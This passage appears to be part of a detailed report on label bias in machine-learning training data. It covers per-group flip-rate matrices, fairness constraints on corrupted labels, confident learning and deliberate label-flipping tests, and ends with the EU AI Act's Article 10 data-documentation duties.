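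PURPLE assumes that group membership is the one feature that affects diagnosis but, once the symptoms are known, has no bearing on who is a true case. An analyst of partner violence could look for other such features. A hospital's screening policy might qualify if it changes who is asked about violence but is unrelated to who suffers it.

Diagnosis times help when the features have no clear meaning. Many cases probably remain undiagnosed in a group of patients if diagnoses are still arriving when follow-up ends, and few if they stopped long before. In records of 33,137 children, 1.28% of whom had an autism diagnosis, a neural network that used the timing ranked children best. Its features were 256 abstract numbers summarising each child's records before age two. But timing can mislead. With more undiagnosed cases in the simulation, one time-based model's score fell to 0.63, compared with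 0.78 for treating missing diagnoses as negatives.

Timing would also help less with partner violence. Weng and Engelhard define a positive as someone who would eventually receive the diagnosis, so a woman who never tells a doctor would count as a negative.

Another option is to supply the true-label probability for the diagnosed patients. In Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues' *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026), each labeled positive comes with a confidence score, such as the share of annotators who called it positive. Dividing the observed-label probability by this score gives the diagnosis rate among true cases. If 5% of similar patients have a diagnosis and the true probability is 20%, doctors detect a quarter of the cases, so each diagnosed patient represents four true cases. With accurate scores, adding up these weights would also give the base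 rate.

Kumagai and colleagues prove that the scores need only be in the right order for the method to learn the best possible ranking of patients. Correct order is not enough to compare base rates, because scores that are all too high in one group would distort the ratio. The method also requires every kind of true case to have some chance of a diagnosis.

Estimating the diagnosis rate from the records alone is less promising. In *PUe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) weight each labeled positive by the inverse of its estimated chance of being labeled, taking the overall base rate as known. They acknowledge that these estimates can't be completely unbiased. The estimates come from a network trained mainly to tell labeled cases from unlabeled ones, so it learns something close to the observed-label probability, which is again the product of the true rate and the diagnosis rate. For positives,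 that product equals the diagnosis rate when the features determine the true label, as they do for clear images of digits. On those images, the weights raised accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. On data about Alzheimer's disease, the gains were 0.2 to 1.8 points.

### Measuring the diagnosis rate directly

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares blood test results with medical records for 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort. Unlike the measurements in the other studies, these tests didn't depend on a doctor's suspicion, because UK Biobank tested participants at enrolment whether or not they seemed ill. Among people with values in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of the disease. The figure was 32% for kidney disease and 62% for anemia.

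These shares are not exactly missed-positive rates, because one abnormal value isn't a diagnosis. Years later, the study retested 452 people who had unrecorded anemia-range values, and only 26% were still in that range.

The diagnosis rate varied widely. Jeong and colleagues sorted people with diabetes-range values by how likely a diagnosis was given their earlier records, and the share with a recorded diagnosis rose from 20% in the lowest tenth to 98% in the highest. Some of this rise is circular, since a diagnosis leads to more appointments and prescriptions. For anemia, the chance of a diagnosis within five years rose from 23% for the mildest cases to 54% for the most severe.

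Among participants with values in the anemia range, 57% of non-white participants had a record of anemia, compared with 36% of white participants. The figures were 45% for the most deprived fifth and 34% for the least deprived. Later diagnoses showed similar gaps, which severity did not explain. An analyst who assumed that doctors overlook anemia more often in non-white and deprived patients, and raised those groups' rates more than the others' to compensate, would have made the comparison worse.

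Jeong and colleagues used the blood tests to estimate how the diagnosis rate varied and to correct a model trained on the records. The corrected model found more unrecorded cases of kidney disease and anemia. But a model that used the blood tests as training labels instead of the records did as well or better. For diabetes and kidney disease, this held even when only a random 10% of the training participants had test results.

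No blood test exists for partner violence. The nearest equivalent would be to ask a random sample of patients in confidence, whatever their symptoms, whether they have experienced it, and see what share of those who say yes also have a diagnosis. Women who hide the violence from an interviewer probably hide it from their doctors too, so this would overstate the diagnosis rate. If one group has more such women, it would also distort the comparison between groups.

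## A separate matrix for each group: training fair classifiers

PURPLE needs only the ratio between two groups' diagnosis rates. A developer who wants to train a classifier on biased records usually needs the flip rates themselves, and must choose whether to use a single matrix for everyone or a separate one for each group.

A single matrix is wrong for at least one group whenever the groups' flip rates differ. In the earlier two-group example, it could not reveal any missed positives in group B because group A's ceiling was 1.00. In the clinic example, averaging the two groups' flip rates left a false gap between the groups.

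Averaging can produce probabilities above 100%. Suppose the groups are the same size and have equal base rates, and the labeller misses half of the positives in group B and none in group A. The average missed-positive rate is 0.25, so correcting for it gives someone in group A who is certain to have a positive record a 1 ÷ 0.75 = 133% chance of being positive.

### Two readings of a low ceiling

When group B has its own matrix, its ceiling of 0.50 gives an estimated missed-positive rate of 0.50. But uninformative features could produce the same ceiling even if no positives were missed. This can easily happen to one group and not another. For example, a credit file holds little information about people who have rarely borrowed.

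If flips are one-sided, the two choices give these base rates for group B:

| | Labeller misses half of B's positives (truth: 30%) | B's features are less informative (truth: 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix for both groups | 15% | 15% |
| A separate matrix for B | 30% | 30% |

Each choice is right in one column. In the second column, the separate matrix doubles every probability in group B, so the classifier would accept anyone in that group with more than a 25% chance of being positive.

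The model can also cause a low ceiling. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, point out that networks may be less confident about correctly labelled people from a group with few examples. Their method for discarding suspect records therefore limits how much extremely confident predictions affect the cutoff, so that it discards fewer of these people's records.

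### Fairness constraints on corrupted labels

Wang and colleagues showed in 2021 that a fairness constraint can do harm when flip rates differ between groups. In their first example, group A has 100 people, half of them positive, and all are labelled correctly. Group B has 400 people, also half positive. Its 200 positives are labelled correctly, but 140 of its 200 negatives are labelled positive. A single classifier without access to group membership must accept the same share of the people labelled positive in each group.

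In group A, the recorded positives are the true positives. In group B, they are a mixture:

**share of recorded positives accepted = (1 − w) × share of true positives accepted + w × share of true negatives accepted**

Here w is the share of the group's positive records that are wrong, or 140 ÷ 340 = 41%. The two groups' shares can be equal only if the classifier accepts true negatives as often as true positives, which makes it useless. Its accuracy in group A falls from 100% to 50%, although group A's labels were correct.

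(Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that accepts half of each group as the best one under the constraint. Accepting everyone also satisfies it, and disagrees with 110 records instead of 250. Group A's accuracy is 50% either way.)

Blum and Stangl could recommend the same constraint, equal opportunity, for hiring because only true positives flip in their model, so w is zero. When only true negatives flip, the recorded negatives are a random sample of the true ones, and the safe constraint is to accept the same share of each group's negatives.

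Wang and colleagues found similar harm in census records used to predict income. They flipped 30% of women's labels in both directions and left men's labels alone. Imposing equal opportunity lowered accuracy for men from 80% to 73% and raised the share of men accepted among those whose true label was negative from 47% to 84%.

#### Correcting with each group's matrix

Their remedy uses each group's flip rates to correct both the fairness constraint and the training penalty, and it corrects the penalty with the inverse matrix described earlier. If flips are one-sided and ρ₊ is 0.5, each positive record counts as two positives minus one negative, and each negative record counts as one negative. A group with 15 positive and 85 negative records then counts as 30 positives and 70 negatives, which are the true numbers.

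An alternative penalty, the group-weighted peer loss, compares how well the classifier fits the real records with how well it fits randomly mismatched ones. It needs only the sum of ρ₊ and ρ₋ in each group, at least when half of each group is truly positive.

The corrected constraint is less sound. Wang and colleagues assume that, among people with the same recorded label, the true label is unrelated to the classifier's prediction. This is usually false, because a positive wrongly recorded as negative still tends to resemble other positives. In their second example, a quarter of group B's true positives are recorded as negatives, and a quarter of its true negatives as positives. The classifier accepts 50% of the recorded positives and 17% of the recorded negatives, but 67% of the true positives and none of the true negatives. Their formula estimates the true rates as 42% and 25%. Both estimates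 are less accurate than the uncorrected rates.

The mixture equation above and its counterpart for recorded negatives give the right answer. They also require the base rate, because w depends on it. Two groups with the same matrix but different base rates can therefore have equal error rates on the recorded labels but different true error rates.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues corrupted the training labels and tested on correct ones. For the method with the corrected penalty, the table shows the largest difference between groups in either error rate, followed by accuracy.

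| Data | No correction | True flip rates | Estimated flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2 groups | 8.4%, 76% | 1.5%, 81% | 1.4%, 76% |
| COMPAS rearrest, 4 groups | 12.9%, 54% | 0.9%, 66% | 2.5%, 59% |
| German credit, 2 groups | 2.7%, 71% | 11.8%, 69% | 11.1%, 72% |

The correction narrowed the gaps in the first two datasets, perhaps mainly through the penalty, which is exact. Estimating the flip rates lowered accuracy there by 5 to 7 points. In the German data, which cover only 1,000 people, the correction made the gap four times as wide.

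### Equal calibration on biased records

*On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) studies calibration across groups, or group sufficiency. This means that people with the same score should be equally likely to be truly positive, regardless of group. When base rates differ, developers generally have to choose between group sufficiency and equal error rates, as in the COMPAS dispute.

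A score can satisfy group sufficiency for the recorded labels but not for the true ones. Suppose that in each group, 40% of the people with a certain score are recorded as positive. If the labeller misses no positives in group A and half of them in group B, then 40% of these people are truly positive in group A and 80% in group B. This can happen unintentionally, because ordinary training tends to produce equal calibration across groups on whatever labels it uses.

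Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the gap between a group's true-positive share at a given score and everyone's. With two labels, it becomes

**gap = (r_g − r) ÷ s_g + [(r − ρ₋g) ÷ s_g − (r − ρ₋) ÷ s]**

- r_g and r are the shares of people with that score who have positive records, in the group and overall.
- s_g and s are the slopes, 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, for the group's matrix and for a pooled matrix.
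- ρ₋g and ρ₋ are the false-positive label rates in the same two matrices.

The first term measures unequal calibration on the records. The term in square brackets measures how far the group's matrix differs from the pooled one. Making the score fair on the records removes only the first term.

The remaining term can be zero, because two different matrices may agree at one recorded rate. With one-sided flips in both groups, that rate is zero, so there is a gap at any score where some people have positive records. A score that is fair on the true labels must therefore look unfair on the recorded ones. In the example, group A would need twice as many positive records as group B at every score.

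The formula is not quite exact, because the pooled matrix weights the groups by their size. If both groups have equally many people at the score in the example, 60% of them are truly positive, but the pooled missed-positive rate of 0.25 gives 40 ÷ 0.75 = 53%. Two-thirds of the true positives at that score belong to group B, so the correct average missed-positive rate there is one-third. The main conclusion still holds, because comparing the groups requires only each group's own matrix.

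### Penalising what the group reveals

To reduce the gap, Zhang and colleagues add a term to the training penalty, called CMI-REG. It measures how much knowing a person's group would improve a prediction of the true label from the score. If the group adds nothing, the score means the same for everyone. For each batch of training data, the method works as follows:

1. Train one small model to predict the true label from the score alone, and another to predict it from the score and the group. Both learn from the records by forward correction, using the matrix of each person's group.
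2. Estimate how much better the second model predicts the true labels, using the inverse of each group's matrix to cancel the errors in the records on average.
3. Add that difference, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the classifier's training penalty, and update the classifier.

They prove that, with two labels, the average gap is at most 0.71 times the square root of this information measure. The classifier doesn't need a person's group as an input when it makes predictions.

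A second version, SUF-REG, penalises the gap formula directly. In eight tests with artificial label errors, CMI-REG produced the smallest gap seven times and SUF-REG once. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to numerical difficulties. The pooled matrix, which only SUF-REG uses, may also contribute.

#### The eight datasets

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Cases | Groups | Label errors |
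|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | Women and men | Artificial |
| Income | Income band | 1,445,699 | Women and men | Artificial |
| LSAC | Passing the bar exam | 18,337 | Race | Artificial |
| Crime | A community's level of violent crime | 1,994 | Majority Black or not | Artificial |
| Grades | Passing a school exam | 856 | Girls and boys | Real |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | 448,000 | Mentions an identity or not | Real |
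| Clothing1M | Type of clothing | 1,072,409 | Face in the picture or not | Real |
| CIFAR-10NS | Object in a picture | 60,000 | Grey or colour | Real |

In the main tests, only one group in each dataset had artificial label errors. For Adult and LSAC, these were one-sided flips like those in Blum and Stangl's model, with ρ₊ at 0.75 for women in Adult and 0.40 for white applicants in LSAC. For the two datasets with more than two labels, each mislabeled record received the next label.

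#### Results with known matrices

The researchers gave the method the true matrices and used correctly labelled cases to choose the model settings. They compared seven standard training penalties with and without the added term. With the most common penalty, CMI-REG lowered the average gap in Adult from 0.029 to 0.016, close to the 0.013 of a model trained on correct labels. A gap of 0.029 means a group's true-positive share at a given score differs from the overall share by about three percentage points on average.

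The method can also lower the gap without producing a useful model. The smallest gap on LSAC, 0.050, came from a model that ranked a random positive above a random negative only 26% of the time, far worse than guessing.

### Estimating each group's matrix

When they did not supply the true matrices, Zhang and colleagues estimated them by confident learning, a method that looks for records that a model confidently contradicts. Wang and colleagues also used it, separately for each group:

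1. Train a model on the records and estimate everyone's observed-label probability.
2. Average these probabilities over the group's recorded positives. Anyone at or above that average counts as a likely positive.
3. Do the same for recorded negatives. Anyone at or below their average counts as a likely negative.
4. Count the likely positives with negative records and the likely negatives with positive records, and turn the counts into flip rates.

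In the earlier hiring example, a quarter of each group looks strong. Strong-looking applicants have a 90% chance of a positive record in group A and 45% in group B, and the others have 10% and 5%. With accurate probabilities, the steps give these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for a likely positive | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Estimated ρ₊ (truth) | 0.10 (0) | 0.55 (0.50) |
| Estimated ρ₋ (truth) | 0.10 (0) | 0.05 (0) |

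The estimate for group B is close, but the method also reports errors in group A, where there are none. It treats any label that is unlikely given the features as a mistake, although one in ten strong-looking applicants is truly unqualified.

If two equally large groups shared one pair of cutoffs, the cutoff for a likely positive would be 0.58. No one in group B reaches it, so the method would find none of the group's missed positives. It would also mark a quarter of group B's positive records as wrong, although all are correct.

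Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, found the same failure in a simulation of 10,000 people. The labeller missed 40% of positives in the minority group and marked 20% of negatives in the majority group as positive. Ordinary confident learning discarded many correctly labelled positives from the minority group, which left that group's data with a higher missed-positive rate than discarding records at random would have. Training a separate model for each group, with separate cutoffs, avoided this.

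They also tested the separate version on hate speech about young adults and seniors. The observed label was the answer to one survey question, and a more careful measure covering eight aspects of hate speech stood in for the truth. The separate version found more of the wrong labels than the ordinary one, with similar precision.

However, discarding suspect records does not restore the base rate. In the hiring example, 14% of group B's remaining applicants would have positive records, although 30% of the group is qualified.

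#### Results with estimated matrices

In their hardest test, Zhang and colleagues used estimated matrices and chose the model settings using corrupted labels, as a developer without any correct labels would have to. The table compares the average gaps for one-sided and next-label errors, with the same common training penalty throughout.

| | Known matrices: without → with CMI-REG | Estimated matrices: without → with CMI-REG | Trained on correct labels |
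|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.029 → 0.016 | 0.026 → 0.023 | 0.013 |
| Income | 0.040 → 0.033 | 0.065 → 0.079 | 0.003 |
| LSAC | 0.108 → 0.072 | 0.109 → 0.102 | 0.018 |
| Crime | 0.075 → 0.065 | 0.072 → 0.078 | 0.046 |

The gains shrank in Adult and LSAC and reversed in the other two datasets. In LSAC, CMI-REG also lowered the chance of ranking a random positive above a random negative from 56% to 48%. Across all seven penalties, a model with one of the added terms still had the smallest gap in six of eight tests. In LSAC, though, that model ranked positives above negatives only 28% of the time.

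Other tests changed only the matrix and still used correct labels to choose settings. The errors ran in both directions, and in Adult 80% of women's labels were wrong. CMI-REG reached a gap of 0.047 with the known matrix and 0.101 with the estimated one. This test is unusually severe because ρ₊ and ρ₋ add up to 1.6 for women, so a positive record makes a true positive less likely. Someone who knows the matrix can reverse the labels, but confident learning assumes they are mostly right. The newer estimator from de Juan and colleagues also assumes such cases don't occur.

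With 75% of women's labels wrong in the Adult dataset and the matrix known, CMI-REG cut the gap from 0.100 to 0.028. This matches the paper's headline result, a reduction of up to 7.2 percentage points.

The datasets with real errors offer little evidence either way. In three of them, ordinary training already produced a gap below 0.01. In Grades, CMI-REG changed the gap from 0.050 to 0.047, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 across runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real label errors often don't follow the class-dependent pattern, and that these datasets may contain little group bias.

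They also state that estimating the matrices is "impossible in general without further information or assumptions". *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* similarly says that correction without knowledge of the true labels or the bias is an unmet need.

#### Making the groups equally wrong

An error in one group's estimated matrix creates new unfairness by making that group's corrected probabilities too high or too low compared with the other group's.

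Liu and Wang (2021), in *Can Less be More?*, avoid the matrix by adding label errors to the cleaner group until both groups' flip rates match. To find the cleaner group without true labels, they check how often near neighbours' recorded labels agree, again assuming that neighbours share a true label.

The same idea would work for equal calibration with one-sided flips. If the labeller misses half of group B's positives and none of group A's, relabelling a random half of group A's positive records as negative gives both groups the same matrix. A score that is equally calibrated on the new labels is then equally calibrated on the true labels. The relabelling loses half of group A's positive labels. For equal error rates, matching the flip rates is enough only if the base rates also match.

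### When one matrix per group is not enough

Using a separate matrix for each group still assumes that, within a group, corruption depends only on the true class. In the earlier example, the labeller misses 80% of qualified applicants with unconventional careers and 20% of other qualified applicants, which averages to 50%. If one applicant of each kind has a 60% chance of being qualified, their observed-label probabilities are 12% and 48%. Correcting with the average rate gives 24% and 96%. The group's estimated base rate is correct, but the classifier learns to reject the applicant with the unconventional career and accept the other.

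Such variation occurs in real data. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a statistical test showing that label errors in Clothing1M depend on the pictures' features. Methods that discard suspect records don't assume constant rates, but according to the survey they can do considerably worse on such errors, because right and wrong labels become harder to tell apart.

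Menon and colleagues prove that if the flip rate depends on the features but not on the true label, and most labels are right for every kind of person, the classifier that is most accurate on the recorded labels is also the most accurate on the true labels. This result doesn't cover one-sided flips, which depend on the true label. A similar result for ranking people holds for a broad class of errors that depend on both the features and the true label. Neither result ensures fairness between groups.

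Researchers have tried to correct directly for errors that depend on features. *GFLC* (2025) lists a fairness method by Wu and colleagues (2022) and a method by Tjandra and Wiens (2023) that makes no assumption about the pattern of errors. Zhang and colleagues note that Wu's method aims at counterfactual fairness, not equal calibration. Counterfactual fairness concerns how a prediction would change if the person's group were different. The two penalty terms that Zhang and colleagues propose become biased when the errors depend on features.

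#### Small groups and combinations of attributes

Matrices estimated from smaller groups are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues derive an error limit for counting flips against known true labels, which is easier than estimating the rates without true labels. With two equally common labels and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.06 for a group of 10,000 and 0.19 for a group of 1,000.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped labels at random in several datasets and measured calibration in the largest and smallest groups (*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*). Changing 5% of the training labels significantly altered calibration in the smallest groups. In an image test of three training methods designed to withstand label errors, the larger group's calibration stayed stable until about 25% of labels were wrong, but the smaller group's, with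 30% of the data, was sensitive even to low error rates.

Labellers may also treat combinations of attributes differently. A matrix for women averages the rates for Black and white women, which hides differences between them just as a single matrix for everyone hides differences between women and men. Zhang and colleagues consider only one attribute at a time. Wang and colleagues divided the COMPAS data by both race and gender, but they set the four groups' flip rates themselves. With real records, each further division at least halves the data for some groups and adds two unknown flip rates for every new group.

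## Deliberately flipped labels and data-bias records for the EU AI Act

A developer who cannot estimate a group's flip rates can still find out how much label errors would matter, by adding errors on purpose:

1. Take a dataset whose labels seem trustworthy and set part of it aside for testing.
2. In the rest, flip a chosen share of one group's positives to negative.
3. Train a classifier on the altered labels.
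4. Measure its accuracy for each group on the untouched test labels, then repeat with other shares.

The chosen share is the group's missed-positive rate, ρ₊, and ρ₋ is zero, so the researcher knows exactly how much corruption was added. Step 4 requires the untouched labels because a test set with the same errors can hide the damage, as happened with the celebrity portraits.

The flips multiply each group member's probability of a positive label in the data by 1 − ρ₊. If the classifier can tell who belongs to the group and accepts people above 50%, it will accept members only if their true probability exceeds 50% ÷ (1 − ρ₊). That threshold is 62.5% when ρ₊ is 0.2, and when ρ₊ is above 0.5 the classifier accepts nobody in the group.

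If the features carry no information about group membership, the flipped labels affect predictions for everyone equally. Suppose the group makes up 11% of the data and otherwise resembles the rest. Flipping all its positive labels then raises the true probability needed for a positive prediction from 50% to 50 ÷ 0.89 = 56% for everyone.

### Flipping 0, 20, 80 and 100% of positives

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* to find out which faults in training data do the most harm and to help developers document such faults for the EU's 2024 AI Act. They compared label flips with under-representation, which they created by removing some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data.

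The table gives the share of the group's actual positives that the classifier found, averaged over ten training runs. The second column shows how well a separate model could recognise the group from the other features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is for training data with correct labels but no members of the group.

| Positive label, disadvantaged group | Group recognisable | No flips | 20% | 80% | 100% | Group left out |
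|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.93 | 53% | 40% | 7% | 5% | 41% |
| High income, unmarried people | 0.99 | 29% | 22% | 3% | 2% | 37% |
| No reoffence, Black defendants | 0.69 | 68% | 55% | 11% | 7% | 72% |
| Low violent crime, communities not classed as white | 0.98 | 57% | 50% | 25% | 18% | 63% |
| Employed, non-white people | 0.68 | 79% | 77% | 69% | 66% | 78% |
| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 82% | 78% | 60% | 54% | 85% |
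| Chest disease on X-ray, women | 1.00 | 44% | 40% | 18% | 3% | 39% |
| Skin tumour, people with dark skin | 0.89 | 61% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 58% |

Flipping 20% of the positives lowered the rate by 2 to 13 points, and flipping 80% lowered it by 10 to 57. Removing 20% or 80% of the group from the training data changed the rate by at most 4 points. Removing the whole group raised the rate in four of the eight rows.

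Ceccon and colleagues warn against using this result to excuse neglect of inclusion, and suggest saving scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing. Poor representation also hurt some models more than the table shows. For example, leaving women out of the income data cut a random forest's rate from 54% to 34%.

They also conclude that a group may be better off left out of the training data if 20% of its positives have wrong labels. The evidence for this is weak. Leaving the group out narrowed the gap between groups in six of the eight comparisons, but the change was larger than its standard deviation only for unmarried people. For them, leaving the group out had narrowed the gap even with correct labels.

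In the third row, the positive label is "no reoffence", so the flips turn Black defendants who did not reoffend into recorded reoffenders. The COMPAS bounds rest on the opposite assumption, that real offences go unrecorded.

The other reason is that the gap between groups does not show the harm. The rate for white defendants also fell, from 85% to 22%, because the classifier could not easily tell the groups apart. The gap was 17 points with no flips and 15 points with every positive flipped, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have concluded that the flips were harmless.

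### Why harm grows when the model can recognise the group

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured how easily a neural network could identify a patient's group from a medical image. On the same scale as above, the results ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

They then relabelled a random 25% of one group's positives as negative. For each of eleven combinations of dataset and group, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on unaltered labels. Accuracy showed no statistically significant fall in the five combinations where the group was hardest to recognise, all below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy the easier it was to recognise, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

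A model's prediction for an image is an average of the patterns it has learned for each group, weighted by the probability, judging from the image, that the patient belongs to that group. Suppose half of the patients belong to the mislabelled group. If the image contains no information about the group, the model weights the patterns equally and flags anyone whose true probability exceeds 50 ÷ 0.875 = 57%. If the image reveals the group, the threshold is 67% for the mislabelled group and 50% for the other.

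The other group's correct labels therefore partly protect a hidden group, but the remaining damage affects everyone. Jones and colleagues warn that comparisons between groups may then fail to detect the bias, as the COMPAS example shows.

Their experiment cannot fully separate the effect of recognisability from that of image type, because all six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and the other five were not. Ceccon and colleagues partly address this within individual datasets by repeatedly removing the feature most closely related to the group and retraining the classifier. As the group became harder to recognise, the same flips widened the gap between groups less. This reduction was larger in the income data, where the group was easy to recognise at the start, than in the employment data.

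### Scores that need no trusted labels

Flipping labels shows what a known error does to a classifier. Ceccon and colleagues also want to detect errors already in the data, and propose a "data bias profile" with three numbers:

- **Representation:** the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's.
- **Recognisability:** how well a model can identify the group from the other features.
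- **Separation:** how much better a classifier separates recorded positives from recorded negatives when the positives, or both, come from the advantaged group.

The separation score is the one meant to reveal label bias. It averages two differences. The first is the difference between the groups in how often a recorded positive outranks a recorded negative from the same group. The second is the difference between how often an advantaged positive outranks a disadvantaged negative and how often a disadvantaged positive outranks an advantaged negative.

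In the earlier hiring example, the labeller misses half of group B's qualified applicants. A classifier that matched the recorded probabilities exactly would have a separation score of about 0.15, counting ties as half. With correct labels in that example, the score would be zero. But the records, and so the score, would be the same if every label were already correct and group B had a base rate of 15% and less informative features.

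Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that correctly reflect differences between groups. They set no threshold for excessive bias and recommend the profile for comparing datasets. In nearly every dataset they tested, the separation score rose as they flipped more labels, though it barely rose in COMPAS. The tests show that the score responds to added errors, but they do not show how many errors a given score implies.

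*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* also looks for group label bias without trusted labels. It applies confident learning, which flags records with labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions, to every pixel of an outline. For each image, it divides the number of suspect pixels by the total area covered by the recorded outline, the model's outline, or both. A second score is negative if the recorded outlines are too small and positive if they are too large.

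When the researchers shrank half of the women's outlines in the celebrity portraits, the direction score was −6.1%, which was correct. When they shrank all of them, the score weakened to −2.9% because the model had learned the shrunken outlines as normal. The number of pixels that seemed to be missing from the outlines fell from 86 million to 27 million, although twice as many outlines were wrong.

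The direction score is also weak evidence that errors are one-sided. Although half of the outlines were shrunk and none enlarged, the audit still found 39 million pixels that seemed wrongly included. Some may be errors in the original outlines, and others may be the model's own mistakes. A score near zero can mean few errors or errors in both directions that cancel out.

In a collection of skin-lesion images, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers altered anything. Annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, or those lesions may be harder to outline. The paper treats its scores only as indicators because they may reflect model error or real differences in difficulty.

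### What Article 10 asks, and when

Article 10 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires suitable practices for managing the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. These practices cover labelling, assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and checks for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

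The data must also suit the system's purpose, represent the population well enough and contain as few errors and gaps as possible, according to the text quoted in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, a passage from the Act's preamble, includes labels in these requirements. None of these provisions names a test for label bias or sets an acceptable flip rate.

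The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed these duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect. Article 10 now applies from:

- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, listed in Annex I.

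Systems already on the market before these dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The amendment also moved the rule on sensitive data from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. Developers often need to know people's ethnicity or health to compare flip rates between groups. Article 4a lets them process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so they have to document any analysis of label errors before then.

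The amendment extends this permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, but does not require them to look for bias.

Technical standards could eventually fill in the details, since the Act presumes that systems meeting its official "harmonised" standards comply with the matching requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, has been published and the others are still in development. The German standards body DIN lists a draft on bias, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), which covers data used to build or assess an AI system.

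### What a record can honestly contain

The Act requires a statement of what the data are supposed to measure, and a developer could document label errors there. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on its diagnoses. In group B, 15% of patients have a diagnosis, and no patient's features imply more than a 50% chance of one. As in the earlier example, experts reread the files of 200 randomly chosen patients without a diagnosis and found 35 missed cases. They also checked 100 diagnoses and found no errors.

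| Entry | What the hospital can write for group B |
|---|---|
| True and observed label | Having the disease; having a diagnosis on file |
| Assumed direction of flips | Doctors miss cases but almost never diagnose healthy patients |
| Evidence for the direction | No errors in 100 diagnoses, so probably at most 3% are wrong |
| Range for ρ₊ from the records alone | 0 to 0.50, if flips are one-sided and ρ₊ is the same for everyone in the group |
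| Range for ρ₊ with the checked files | About 0.41 to 0.57, if the experts are right and flips are one-sided |
| Effect on the classifier | Results of tests with flip rates across that range |

The evidence for one-sided flips doesn't justify writing that ρ₋ is zero. If 3% of the diagnoses were wrong and about 30% of the group were ill, ρ₋ would be about 0.006. That would matter little here, but for a rare disease the same number of clean checks would be less reassuring, because even a tiny ρ₋ can make a large share of the diagnoses wrong.

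Without the checked files, the hospital could report only the range from 0 to 0.50 and the assumptions behind it. Reporting a single number, such as 0 or 0.50, would present an assumption as a measurement. Ranges for several groups should appear side by side, because different flip rates could cause a gap in diagnoses between groups.

The last entry depends on how many diagnoses the data already missed before the test. Jones and colleagues note that some of their supposedly clean datasets may already contain missed diagnoses, although they expect the effect to be small. Added flips compound existing ones. If doctors already miss 40% of cases and the developer flips 20% of the remaining positives, the total missed-positive rate is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%. A developer who believed that the records were correct would report the result as the effect of a 20% rate. In a group that the model can recognise,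 it would flag nobody at a 52% rate, but at a 20% rate it would flag everyone whose true risk is above 62.5%.

The hospital should therefore run the test on data with checked labels, using flip rates of 0.41 and 0.57 as well as zero. This would show whether the classifier's errors change much within the range that the evidence allows. It would not narrow the range, because the developer chooses the injected flip rates, which contain no information about the doctors' mistakes. Jones and Glocker (2025) argue more broadly in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that every method for measuring or reducing bias relies on assumptions about how the data came about.
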